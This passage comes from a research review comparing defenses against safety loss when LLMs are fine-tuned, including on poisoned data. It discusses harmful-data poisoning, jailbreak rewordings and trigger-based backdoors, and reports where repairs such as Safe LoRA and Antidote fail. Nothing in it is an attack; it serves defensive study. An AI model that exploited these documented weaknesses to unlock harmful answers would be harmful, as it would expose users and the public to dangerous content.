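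Kim and colleagues' tables don't include results for the models before fine-tuning, so they can't settle whether this explanation is right. It is plausible, because *SafeMERGE* reports 22.7% for the same Llama-2-7B model before training, though under a different test format. If the explanation is right, Llama-2-7B also began with an attack success rate of roughly 5%, so WSR-Tune's 6.9% means its fine-tuning did very little damage to safety.

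AsFT's loss of accuracy varied widely by task. The AsFT paper reported almost no loss on AGNEWS, a news classification task, and Kim and colleagues similarly found AsFT 1.3 points below plain LoRA there. But they found it 13 points behind on medical questions and 22 points behind on science questions. A penalty strength that suits news classification may be much too strong for other tasks.

After full fine-tuning on harmless maths data, at most 0.2% of plain harmful prompts succeeded on any of the six models, so the training barely affected ordinary refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks varied more. On Llama-2-7B, 48.5% of requests reworded with persuasion techniques succeeded after full fine-tuning, compared with 18.0% after WSR-Tune. These results provide little evidence about the kind of damage that Li and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on Alpaca, where plain requests were enough to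 elicit harmful answers.

Scoring the two Llama-2 models with a second judge, WildGuard, changed the attack success rates, but WSR-Tune still had the best balance of safety and task accuracy. On the 7B model, the rates were 17.6% for full fine-tuning, 10.5% for RESTA and 7.4% for WSR-Tune.

WSR-Tune's lead over simpler methods was sometimes small. On the science questions, mixing refusals into the training data gave an attack success rate of 11.2%, compared with 11.3% for WSR-Tune, and both methods had an accuracy of 58.5%. Combining the two on GSM8K gave Llama-2-7B an attack success rate of 9.5%, better than mixing in refusals alone but worse than WSR-Tune alone.

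### The problem with adding the two scores together

Kim and colleagues rank the methods by the change in accuracy minus the change in attack success, both measured against full fine-tuning. WSR-Tune scores highest on all six models but has the lowest attack success on only one, Llama-3.2-3B.

The sum gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which few providers would accept. On Llama-3.1-8B, WSR-Tune scores 5.24 and Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and task examples, scores 4.96. Lisa ranks above WSR-Tune if a successful attack counts 1.2 times as much as a wrong answer. On Qwen, RESTA overtakes WSR-Tune when an attack counts about 4.6 times as much. The Llama-2-7B result depends much less on the weighting, since an attack would have to count almost 12 times as much for AsFT to rank first.

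Another problem is that the sum uses full fine-tuning as the baseline for AsFT and Lisa, even though both train LoRA adapters in these tests. With plain LoRA as the baseline, AsFT's sum on Llama-2-7B rises from −5.95 to +4.14, while Lisa's on Llama-3.1-8B falls from +4.96 to −11.68.

That second reversal happens because full fine-tuning did badly on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain LoRA, with no defense, reached 25.3% accuracy with a 5.8% attack success rate, while WSR-Tune reached 13.7% accuracy with a 5.6% attack success rate. A customer would have gained far more accuracy by switching to LoRA than by adding the defense.

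### Four methods with the same adapters

Kim and colleagues make a fairer comparison in their appendix, where every method trains adapters of the same rank in the same layers. WSR-LoRA is the adapter version of WSR-Tune.

| Attack success / accuracy (%) | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA | Safe LoRA | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 25.9 / 36.2 | 30.8 / 38.7 | 8.3 / 31.1 | 7.4 / 33.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 21.6 / 48.6 | 17.8 / 38.4 | 3.6 / 42.3 | 3.0 / 44.8 |
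| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 8.2 / 24.8 | 9.4 / 22.4 | 6.3 / 23.0 | 6.8 / 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 5.8 / 25.3 | 6.6 / 23.2 | 3.9 / 22.0 | 4.2 / 24.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 3.1 / 71.2 | 4.4 / 70.7 | 3.2 / 73.7 | 3.0 / 73.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 12.9 / 70.7 | 11.3 / 68.2 | 4.9 / 69.3 | 5.2 / 70.8 |

Safe LoRA is safer than SaLoRA in every row, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Both results could hold, because Li and colleagues mainly used plain harmful prompts, while nearly all the successful attacks here are jailbreaks. SaLoRA may keep a model safe against direct requests but not disguised ones. However, when Li and colleagues tested one automated jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, they found SaLoRA about as safe as the original model. The training also differed, with three epochs here instead of one and a higher learning rate.

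Safe LoRA and WSR-LoRA are about equally safe, with average attack success rates of 5.0% and 4.9%. WSR-LoRA is more accurate on five of the six models, and by 1.8 points on average across all six. We would expect a small accuracy advantage at equal safety if training can partly work around a constraint. But the difference could also come from the methods' different subspaces, or from tuning, since Kim and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method.

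### SafeMERGE against other repairs

A repair wins in *SafeMERGE*, whose researchers fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to two sets of plain harmful requests. These are averages over the eight combinations of model and task:

| | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful rate, DirectHarm (%) | Harmful rate, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
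| Aligned model | 60.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Plain LoRA | 70.3 | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| SafeInstruct | 70.3 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| Merging with the aligned model | 67.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

SafeMERGE matches Safe LoRA's accuracy with about half the harmful rate on DirectHarm. It had an advantage over Safe LoRA, because its safe partner model was trained on several hundred refusals. This training explains how its harmful rate could be lower than the aligned model's for every model except Llama-2.

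SafeInstruct is the more informative comparison because it mixes refusals from the same public dataset into the customer's training data. Both methods therefore draw on similar safety examples, SafeInstruct during training and SafeMERGE afterwards. SafeMERGE had the lower DirectHarm rate in seven of the eight cases and tied in the other. Its accuracy was higher in all eight, though only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. These results favor keeping the safety training separate from the customer's. However, the comparison doesn't include SaLoRA, WSR-Tune or any other method that constrains the weights during training.

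The pattern held on three telecommunications datasets. Training on one of them raised Llama-2's DirectHarm rate from 5.0% to 36.7%. SafeMERGE lowered the rate to 6.9% with a 0.2-point loss of accuracy, while Safe LoRA lowered it to 10.2% with a 1.4-point loss.

The researchers chose their settings using the test prompts, which tends to inflate the scores of a method with several settings to adjust. They say that earlier work does the same, and they checked one case, Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, by choosing the settings on a fifth of the data and testing on the rest. The best threshold was about 0.7, close to the one in the main results, and the scores were similar. That is reassuring for this case, but they didn't repeat the check for the other models.

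RESTA performed very differently in two papers, so either one read alone would give the wrong impression of it. On Qwen-2.5-7B with GSM8K, Kim and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by half a point and gave the best safety of any method tested. In the SafeMERGE tests, on the same model and task, it cut accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%, barely above the 54.6% before fine-tuning, and left the model less safe than the aligned model. Kim and colleagues repaired a fully fine-tuned model at strength 0.3. The SafeMERGE paper applied RESTA to LoRA adapters at strength 0.5, with a safety vector built from substitute data because the original dataset was unavailable.

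### Measuring safety at the accuracy a customer would choose

Two studies from the National Research Council Canada are useful because neither promotes a defense of its own. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy, as a customer would, and then compare safety. The researchers trained four models on four tasks with checkable answers. For each combination of model and task, they tried four adapter settings over five epochs. They then tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful prompts, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

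The table compares the most accurate plain LoRA model with the most accurate Safe LoRA model. Science10k and ARC contain science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Harmful rate / accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain LoRA | 11.2 / 35.8 | 6.9 / 68.5 | 8.5 / 72.8 | 7.0 / 76.8 |
| GSM8K, Safe LoRA | 7.2 / 32.7 | 3.2 / 67.8 | 6.9 / 79.1 | 5.9 / 81.6 |
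| Science10k, plain LoRA | 10.8 / 55.4 | 3.6 / 74.1 | 14.2 / 75.3 | 5.7 / 77.7 |
| Science10k, Safe LoRA | 8.3 / 47.4 | 6.7 / 69.9 | 8.3 / 76.8 | 9.7 / 75.9 |
| ARC, plain LoRA | 10.7 / 68.6 | 6.5 / 85.6 | 48.7 / 86.9 | 35.8 / 91.0 |
| ARC, Safe LoRA | 4.8 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 85.6 | 5.8 / 85.9 | 18.6 / 91.8 |
| BoolQ, plain LoRA | 17.1 / 87.3 | 7.8 / 90.8 | 5.2 / 90.1 | 7.1 / 91.3 |
| BoolQ, Safe LoRA | 17.1 / 86.6 | 10.0 / 90.7 | 5.2 / 89.9 | 8.2 / 90.9 |

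Safe LoRA lowered the harmful rate in ten of the sixteen cases, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. It lowered accuracy in eleven cases. It did well on GSM8K, even improving both the harmful rate and accuracy of the Qwen models, but on Science10k it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by eight points.

Projection may not have caused all of the higher harmful rates, since the most accurate model before projection may come from a different epoch than the most accurate one after it. A difference in epoch is a less likely explanation for Qwen-3-8B on Science10k, where even the safest Safe LoRA version had a harmful rate of 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for the plain LoRA model in the table. If the researchers projected every version, as the design implies, projection must have made that plain LoRA model less safe.

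The results are very different when versions are chosen for safety instead of accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the safest Safe LoRA version had a harmful rate of 2.5% but an accuracy of 49.7%, only 3.8 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy before training (45.9%).

The ARC figures for Qwen are large partly because the judge, Llama Guard, marked many meaningless answers as unsafe. Fine-tuning on ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and some of the Qwen models then answered harmful requests the same way. Part of Safe LoRA's apparent improvement from 48.7% to 5.8% therefore comes from the model regaining the ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, so that readers can spot incoherent answers. Kim and colleagues' ARC results probably don't have this problem,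 at least on plain prompts, since their fully fine-tuned model still refused all of them.

The choice of harmful prompts can also affect whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or more dangerous. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K maths problems, its harmful rate fell well below the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but rose on a selection of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

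### How much the scores move by chance

Training length is another source of disagreement. In the capability study, harmful rates generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Li and colleagues tested their Alpaca models after a single epoch, when plain LoRA's harmful rate may have been near its peak. But Fraser and colleagues, in the earlier of the two Canadian studies, found that harm rose or stayed high over five epochs on Alpaca and Dolly.

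Differences between the judges may explain this. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model fulfilled a harmful request, while Llama Guard checks the answer for harmful content. The later study applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B during Alpaca training and found that compliance rose overall between the first and fifth epochs, while harmfulness fell.

Fraser and colleagues also measured random variation, using 150 saved models from repeated training runs. Besides the nine-point range between random seeds, they found that a single model's score changed when they asked it the same questions again, and that it generally varied more after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then produced the abuse when given the same prompt again.

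The nine-point range comes from a small model that complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests, so it doesn't directly apply to defenses with harmful rates near 10%. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts, so a harmful rate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone. SafeMERGE's lead over SafeInstruct on Llama-2 with GSM8K, 5.7% against 6.2%, is well within that error. Its consistent lead across models is better evidence of an advantage than any single gap.

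None of the three developers' comparisons reports the range of results across random seeds. The SafeMERGE evaluation also sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's replies fairly random, so repeating it would give somewhat different numbers. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than single runs of five models. They surely are for testing claims that one defense beats another by two or three points.

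### A common test bench

Repeated runs would not help much if every group kept using different tasks. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found that more than 60% of 24 defenses from the preceding year had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. In response, they built a shared toolkit to which researchers can add a defense as a module. The toolkit trains it on standard datasets and runs the same tests on every resulting model.

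The toolkit covers seven tasks, including GSM8K, AGNEWS, Alpaca and Dolly, each in a harmless version and in versions with harmful examples mixed in. It measures safety on AdvBench and on a set of prompts based on providers' usage policies, scoring responses both by refusal keywords and by grades from GPT-4o-mini. Hossain and colleagues demonstrate it with plain LoRA, Lisa, Safe LoRA and Vaccine, a defense that prepares the model before the customer fine-tunes it.

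This would remove many of the differences that make RESTA look good in one paper and bad in another, but not all of them, because whoever adds a method also supplies its settings for each dataset. A bigger weakness is that the standard measures of usefulness, MMLU (general knowledge) and MT-Bench (open-ended conversation), don't measure performance on the task the customer trained for. A defense that stopped the model from learning anything could score well on both, so the toolkit also needs accuracy on that task as a standard measure.

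## Safety when the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples

A model fine-tuned on harmless data loses refusals as a side effect of learning something else. When some of the examples pair harmful questions with compliant answers, training also rewards compliance directly. A constraint then has to counteract that reward throughout training, and a later repair has to remove the learned compliance from the weight update while keeping what the model learned from the other examples.

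Researchers usually simulate contaminated fine-tuning data by replacing a fixed share of an ordinary task dataset with harmful examples. At a poison ratio of 10%, a set of 1,000 examples has 900 from the task and 100 harmful ones. Safe LoRA and GuardSpace both did well in their developers' tests of this kind, but other researchers have had much more mixed results with these defenses.

### Safe LoRA on purely harmful and mixed data

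Hsu and colleagues first tested a training set made up entirely of harmful examples, 100 in total. They compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstruct and BEA, two methods that add refusals to the training data. BEA ties these refusals to a secret phrase that the provider later puts in front of users' prompts.

The table gives GPT-4's grades for chat quality (out of 10) and harmfulness (1 is safest, 5 is worst). It also gives attack success, the share of answers to harmful prompts that contain no refusal phrase.

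| Chat quality / harm grade / attack success | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.31 / 1.06 / 3.0% | 5.18 / 1.10 / 7.3% |
| Plain LoRA | 4.54 / 4.66 / 95.8% | 5.85 / 4.64 / 94.9% |
| SafeInstruct | 5.74 / 1.06 / 1.2% | 5.82 / 1.11 / 3.6% |
| BEA | 5.87 / 1.20 / 7.6% | 6.89 / 1.31 / 10.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.34 / 1.06 / 3.0% | 5.05 / 1.10 / 6.4% |

Safe LoRA projected every adapter here, and all three scores returned to roughly their original values on both models, as they would have if it had deleted the adapters. On Llama-3, training had somehow raised the chat score, and Safe LoRA removed that gain. SafeInstruct kept the gain and had the lowest attack success on both models, using only ten refusal examples.

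A mixed dataset is a harder test because the repair must preserve the useful part of the update. Hsu and colleagues added the same 100 harmful examples to 1,000 dialogues with summaries. The first score below measures word overlap with reference summaries.

| Summary score / harm grade / attack success | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0 / 1.06 / 3.0% | 28.7 / 1.10 / 6.4% | 32.4 / 1.03 / 2.1% |
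| Plain LoRA, summaries only | 49.6 / 1.27 / 9.7% | 49.0 / 1.16 / 7.3% | 49.9 / 1.04 / 1.5% |
| Plain LoRA, mixed data | 50.7 / 2.63 / 45.5% | 49.4 / 1.65 / 20.6% | 50.0 / 3.80 / 93.3% |
| SafeInstruct, mixed data | 50.2 / 1.32 / 10.3% | 48.9 / 1.24 / 8.5% | 50.5 / 3.39 / 90.6% |
| BEA, mixed data | 49.9 / 1.48 / 14.6% | 50.0 / 1.29 / 10.9% | 49.3 / 2.82 / 50.0% |
| Safe LoRA, mixed data | 49.8 / 1.30 / 8.8% | 49.0 / 1.27 / 10.3% | 46.5 / 2.21 / 32.4% |

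On Llama-2, Safe LoRA reversed the loss of safety caused by the harmful examples and barely reduced summary quality. On Llama-3, SafeInstruct was slightly safer than Safe LoRA, with nearly the same summary score. The same 100 examples reduced Gemma's safety far more. Safe LoRA was the best of the three defenses on Gemma, but a third of the attacks still succeeded, and the repair removed about a fifth of what the model had learned about summarizing.

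Hsu and colleagues also raised the share of harmful examples in Llama-2's fine-tuning data to 30% and 50%. Without a defense, the attack success rates were 66.7% and 80.9%. With Safe LoRA and more matrices projected, they were 8.8% and 10.3%, with summary scores of about 49. At 10% harmful data, the undefended model's attack success rate was 18.2% in this experiment but 45.5% in the main one, which nominally used the same settings, so these rates can vary considerably between experiments.

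### GuardSpace from clean data to 20% harmful

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), AGNEWS and GSM8K. They used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and made ten passes through the data.

| Harmful rate / accuracy (%) | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 / 28.9 | 2.4 / 64.7 | 2.4 / 13.8 | 2.4 / 35.8 |
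| Plain LoRA | 48.0 / 94.5 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 40.5 / 67.5 |
| SafeInstruct | 9.2 / 93.4 | 16.8 / 84.3 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 14.5 / 65.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2 / 89.2 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 17.6 / 64.7 |
| AsFT | 6.0 / 93.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 8.1 / 67.9 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 / 95.6 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.4 / 69.8 |

GuardSpace kept the average harmful rate at the original model's level and had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested. One version of Lisa was more accurate on SST-2, at 96.9%, but its harmful rate there was 27.6%. The comparison isn't quite even, because GuardSpace's adapters were much larger than those of the baselines, which probably helped its accuracy. SafeInstruct again used only ten refusals, while GuardSpace used several hundred harmful prompts. The AGNEWS and GSM8K figures for Safe LoRA and AsFT are also identical to those in the AsFT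 paper. Zhang and colleagues followed that paper's setup and seem to have reused its numbers, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about Safe LoRA.

The most impressive result is the sweep over poison ratios on GSM8K:

| Harmful rate / accuracy (%) | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 27.2 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 34.0 / 22.4 | 60.0 / 24.6 |
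| Safe LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 40.8 / 24.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 / 23.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 20.8 / 24.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 / 26.0 | 1.2 / 28.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.8 / 22.4 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

GuardSpace's harmful rate stays below 4% at every poison ratio, while the rates for AsFT and Safe LoRA rise steadily with the ratio, apart from one small dip. We would expect GuardSpace to stay safe because its projector limits how the adapter responds to harmful prompts, whatever the training data contains. Plain LoRA's harmful rate falls from 56% to 34% as the poison ratio rises from 10% to 15%, which is presumably noise, so a single run could be off by 20 points. GuardSpace's lead over AsFT is no larger than that at any one ratio, but it appears at all four ratios above zero and grows with the ratio.

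GuardSpace also did well on two other models fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, its harmful rate was 3.2% and its accuracy was 65.4%, one point below plain LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, GuardSpace and SafeInstruct both had a harmful rate of 2.8%, but SafeInstruct was six points more accurate. Safe LoRA left both models within 1.4 points of their accuracy before fine-tuning. This removed nearly all of the 17 points Qwen had gained from fine-tuning, but gave Gemma the highest accuracy of any defense, because fine-tuning had made Gemma worse at maths.

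### Learning rate and number of epochs

The strongest argument for repairing a model after fine-tuning is that earlier defenses depend on the training settings. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Antidote* that a high learning rate or a large number of epochs breaks defenses applied before or during fine-tuning, and that many tasks need one or the other.

Huang and colleagues tested four defenses. Vaccine and RepNoise harden the model before the customer's data arrives. Lisa and LDIFS act during fine-tuning and are designed to keep the weights or internal features close to those of the aligned model. The harmful rate tended to rise for all four as the learning rate or the number of epochs increased. Lowering the learning rate protected safety but left the model worse at its task. Huang and colleagues argue that a repair made after training can remove harmful weights regardless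 of how they came about.

Their own repair, Antidote, runs harmful questions and answers through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight a score:

$$\text{score}_j = |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here w_j is the weight and X_j the activations it multiplies. Antidote averages the score over 2,000 harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero, or 5% for GSM8K.

A high score means that a weight is active on harmful text, which is different from fine-tuning having made it harmful. After fine-tuning, the toy layer from the start has these weights:

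$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3.3 & 1.1 \\ 1.6 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the harmful prompt (1, 1), each weight's score is its size, so Antidote would delete the weight of 3.3 first. But fine-tuning changed that weight by only 0.3, while it changed the weight of 1.6 by 0.6. The deletion moves the prompt's output from (4.4, 4.8) to (1.1, 4.8), further from the original (4, 4).

Huang and colleagues tested Antidote on a Llama-2-7B base model that they had safety-trained themselves. They used 5,000 SST-2 examples and trained for 20 epochs.

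| Harmful rate (%) | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| RepNoise | 42.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Vaccine | 44.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 94.9 |
| LDIFS | 51.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 93.5 |
| Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 93.1 |
| Antidote | 52.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 93.1 |

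Antidote's harmful rate barely rises as the share of harmful data grows from 5% to 50%, which supports the claim that a repair can be less sensitive to how training went. But the repaired model still gives harmful answers to more than 60% of the prompts. Lisa does slightly better at 5%, and Antidote doesn't help when the data is clean. *Safety at One Shot* describes Antidote's corrective power as limited, which seems fair.

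The argument is also narrower than it first appears, because none of the four failed defenses constrains updates to a subspace. Vaccine and RepNoise impose no constraint once fine-tuning begins. Lisa and LDIFS pull the model towards the aligned one, but a strong enough push from the data can overcome that pull. GuardSpace's projector instead filters whatever adapter training produces. In Zhang and colleagues' test over eight epochs, attack success stayed near its lowest level with the projector but not without it.

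That is only a partial answer, because the eight-epoch test didn't vary the learning rate. An approximate projector protects less as the update grows, so a high learning rate could still do damage. Huang and colleagues also did 20 times as much harmful training as in Zhang and colleagues' standard setup, showing the model 1,000 harmful examples 20 times each instead of 100 examples ten times each. Nobody seems to have tested GuardSpace under those conditions.

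Repairs also have sensitive settings, and acting after training doesn't guarantee a stable result. Safe LoRA, for example, had a harmful rate of 40.8% at the highest poisoning level tested. But as *Antibody* (2026) points out, repair gives a provider more control over the safety of the model it releases, because the provider can act after the customer's settings have had their effect.

### Panacea: adding a perturbation after training

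*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that adding random noise to a poisoned model's weights makes it less harmful, and that more noise helps more. But noise also ruins the model's performance on its task. At the highest noise level tested, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.7%. The observation alone doesn't prove much, because a model that can no longer produce sensible text will pass many safety tests.

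Panacea looks for a perturbation that hurts harmful answers more than it hurts the task. Let h be the model's loss on a set of harmful answers, so that a higher h makes those answers less likely, and let g be its loss on the customer's data. Wang and colleagues solve

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)\big) - g(w)$$

For fixed weights w, the best small perturbation follows the gradient of h, which gives ε = ρ∇h/‖∇h‖. Panacea recalculates ε at every training step, and the λ term moves the weights towards values where adding ε raises h a lot. When training ends, Panacea adds the last ε to the model's weights.

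This makes Panacea a hybrid. Its developers class it as a repair, but the provider must prepare it during fine-tuning and can't apply it to an adapter that a customer has already trained. Nearly all of the reduction in the harmful rate comes from adding the perturbation at the end. On Llama-2-7B with GSM8K at a 10% poison ratio, the harmful rate was 45.8% after ordinary training, 44.3% after Panacea's training without the perturbation, and 20.1% with it. Accuracy stayed between 16.0% and 16.7%. A λ ten times larger lowered the harmful rate to 5.3% but cut accuracy to 8.7%.

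Wang and colleagues also compared repairs on models that companies had already aligned, again on GSM8K at 10%:

| Harmful rate / accuracy (%) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.2 / 20.0 | 54.4 / 77.0 | 28.9 / 67.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8 / 20.5 | 56.8 / 76.3 | 29.9 / 67.5 |
| Antidote | 37.3 / 20.4 | 31.0 / 76.9 | 23.3 / 59.3 |
| Panacea | 35.7 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 80.3 | 19.8 / 66.1 |

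Panacea had the lowest harmful rate on all three. It did well on Gemma, but on Llama-2 it removed only a quarter of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by almost three points. Antidote and Panacea share a researcher, Tiansheng Huang, so neither paper is an independent check on the other.

### An independent benchmark

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, had no defense of their own to promote. In May 2026 they published tests of attacks and defenses on models with one to four billion parameters. (They are a different group from the developers of SaLoRA.)

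The SaLoRA paper mixed 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs from AdvBench into 5,000 training examples, a poison ratio of 5%. It then gave each model 100 harmful prompts and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Attack success (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 | 0 |
| Plain LoRA, harmless data | 5 | 1 |
| SaLoRA, harmless data | 1 | 1 |
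| Plain LoRA, 5% harmful | 96 | 94 |
| SaLoRA, 5% harmful | 84 | 88 |

SaLoRA made little difference on the poisoned data. The improvement on Qwen was six answers, which could be chance. Li, Liu and colleagues instead recommend the method for preventing accidental damage, because models fine-tuned with it on harmless data refused 99% of harmful prompts. But plain LoRA did almost as well in that test and even made Llama safer than it was before training, so there was too little damage to show that SaLoRA prevents it.

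SaLoRA's poor result on harmful data is easier to believe because the method also did worse than every baseline in Zhang and colleagues' own setup. The result also fits SaLoRA's design, which leaves most of a layer's output directions free to change.

Some of the benchmark's other results deserve less weight. Lisa lowered the harmful rate on the same two instruct models from about 90% to 78% after training on SST-2 with harmful examples mixed in. However, accuracy on SST-2, which has only two possible answers, was between 53% and 55% with or without Lisa. Undefended models reached about 95% in Huang and colleagues' tests, so the benchmark's training or scoring had evidently gone wrong.

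Li, Liu and colleagues tested repairs only against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when the input contains a hidden trigger. In the most relevant test, the trigger unlocked answers to harmful requests. These are the attack success rates with the trigger present, before and after each repair:

| Before → after repair (%) | Safe LoRA | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 → 100 | 94 → 100 |
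| Llama-3.2-3B | 74 → 62 | 64 → 98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 80 → 70 | 84 → 44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 → 36 | 70 → 70 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8 → 0 | 4 → 6 |

Safe LoRA helped a little on most models and did no serious harm. Antidote worked on one instruct model, but on the Llama-3.2-3B base model it raised compliance with trigger-free harmful prompts from 4% to 88%. Antidote deletes weights that are active on harmful text, which apparently removed what little refusal behavior the model had. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, and the rates vary a lot between runs. The same attack on Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 4% and 8% of the time in these two tests and 56% in another.

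Two more tests show that a repair can't undo changes in weights it never touches, or in places where its reference directions carry little information. One backdoor was in the table that turns words into activations, which neither repair edits. Safe LoRA removed it in one of six cases and left it essentially intact in three. That backdoor changed the model's answers on classification tasks, so the result isn't direct evidence about refusals. Another backdoor came from a separately trained adapter for the feed-forward layers. Its success rate started at 90% or more in nearly every case, and Safe LoRA lowered it by at most four points.

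### Why the same defense gets such different results

Safe LoRA's record on Llama-2-7B-Chat with about 10% harmful data shows how far apart the results can be:

| Test | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, summaries | 45.5% | 8.8% | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SST-2 | 48.0% | 11.2% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AGNEWS | 17.6% | 5.6% | 79% |
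| Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K | 56.0% | 36.0% | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | 47.2% | 46.8% | Almost none |

The most likely cause of the difference is how much of the update each group projected. Hsu and colleagues chose the number of matrices to project that best balanced safety and summary quality. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both of Safe LoRA's scores are so close to plain LoRA's that the repair can hardly have changed the model. The two methods also have identical scores on the clean data in Zhang and colleagues' sweep, even though the paper describes projecting 40 layers. The last row therefore probably understates what Safe LoRA can do at a higher threshold.

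The choice of harmful examples and test prompts matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data from BeaverTails and tested it on two sets of prompts, one of which was AdvBench. They then repeated the AdvBench test with harmful training data from a different source.

| Harmful rate (%) | BeaverTails data, BeaverTails prompts | BeaverTails data, AdvBench prompts | Other data, AdvBench prompts |
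|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.8 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Vaccine | 25.4 | 49.6 | 73.7 |
| Panacea | 20.1 | 1.5 | 41.7 |

Vaccine looks like a useful defense in the first column but makes the model much worse in the second. Panacea looks nearly perfect in the second but lets through two in five attacks in the third. The poison ratio is 10% in all three, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of how strong an attack is. This may also partly explain why 5% harmful data did so much damage in the May 2026 benchmark, which took its harmful examples from AdvBench.

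The starting model also matters. The Llama-2 model that Huang and colleagues aligned themselves gave harmful answers to 52.3% of prompts after training on clean SST-2 data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta's chat version stayed below 10% after training on clean GSM8K data. Antidote therefore started with a model whose refusals were already weak, and deleting weights can't add refusals the model never learned.

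Training length probably doesn't explain SaLoRA's failure. If the poisoned run used a single pass, as the harmless one did, the model saw a harmful example only 250 times. GuardSpace preserved safety with four times as many exposures. Different scoring methods may account for some of the gap, because the benchmark counted responses without refusal phrases, while GuardSpace's classifier checked for unsafe content. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) measures content safety and refusals separately and combines a defense that mainly improves content with one that mainly preserves refusals.

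Repeated runs would help distinguish real differences from noise. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) trains for longer than usual to expose every defense to harmful data for a sustained period, and reports the mean and spread over three random seeds. It would be worth testing both GuardSpace and SaLoRA in a similar way.

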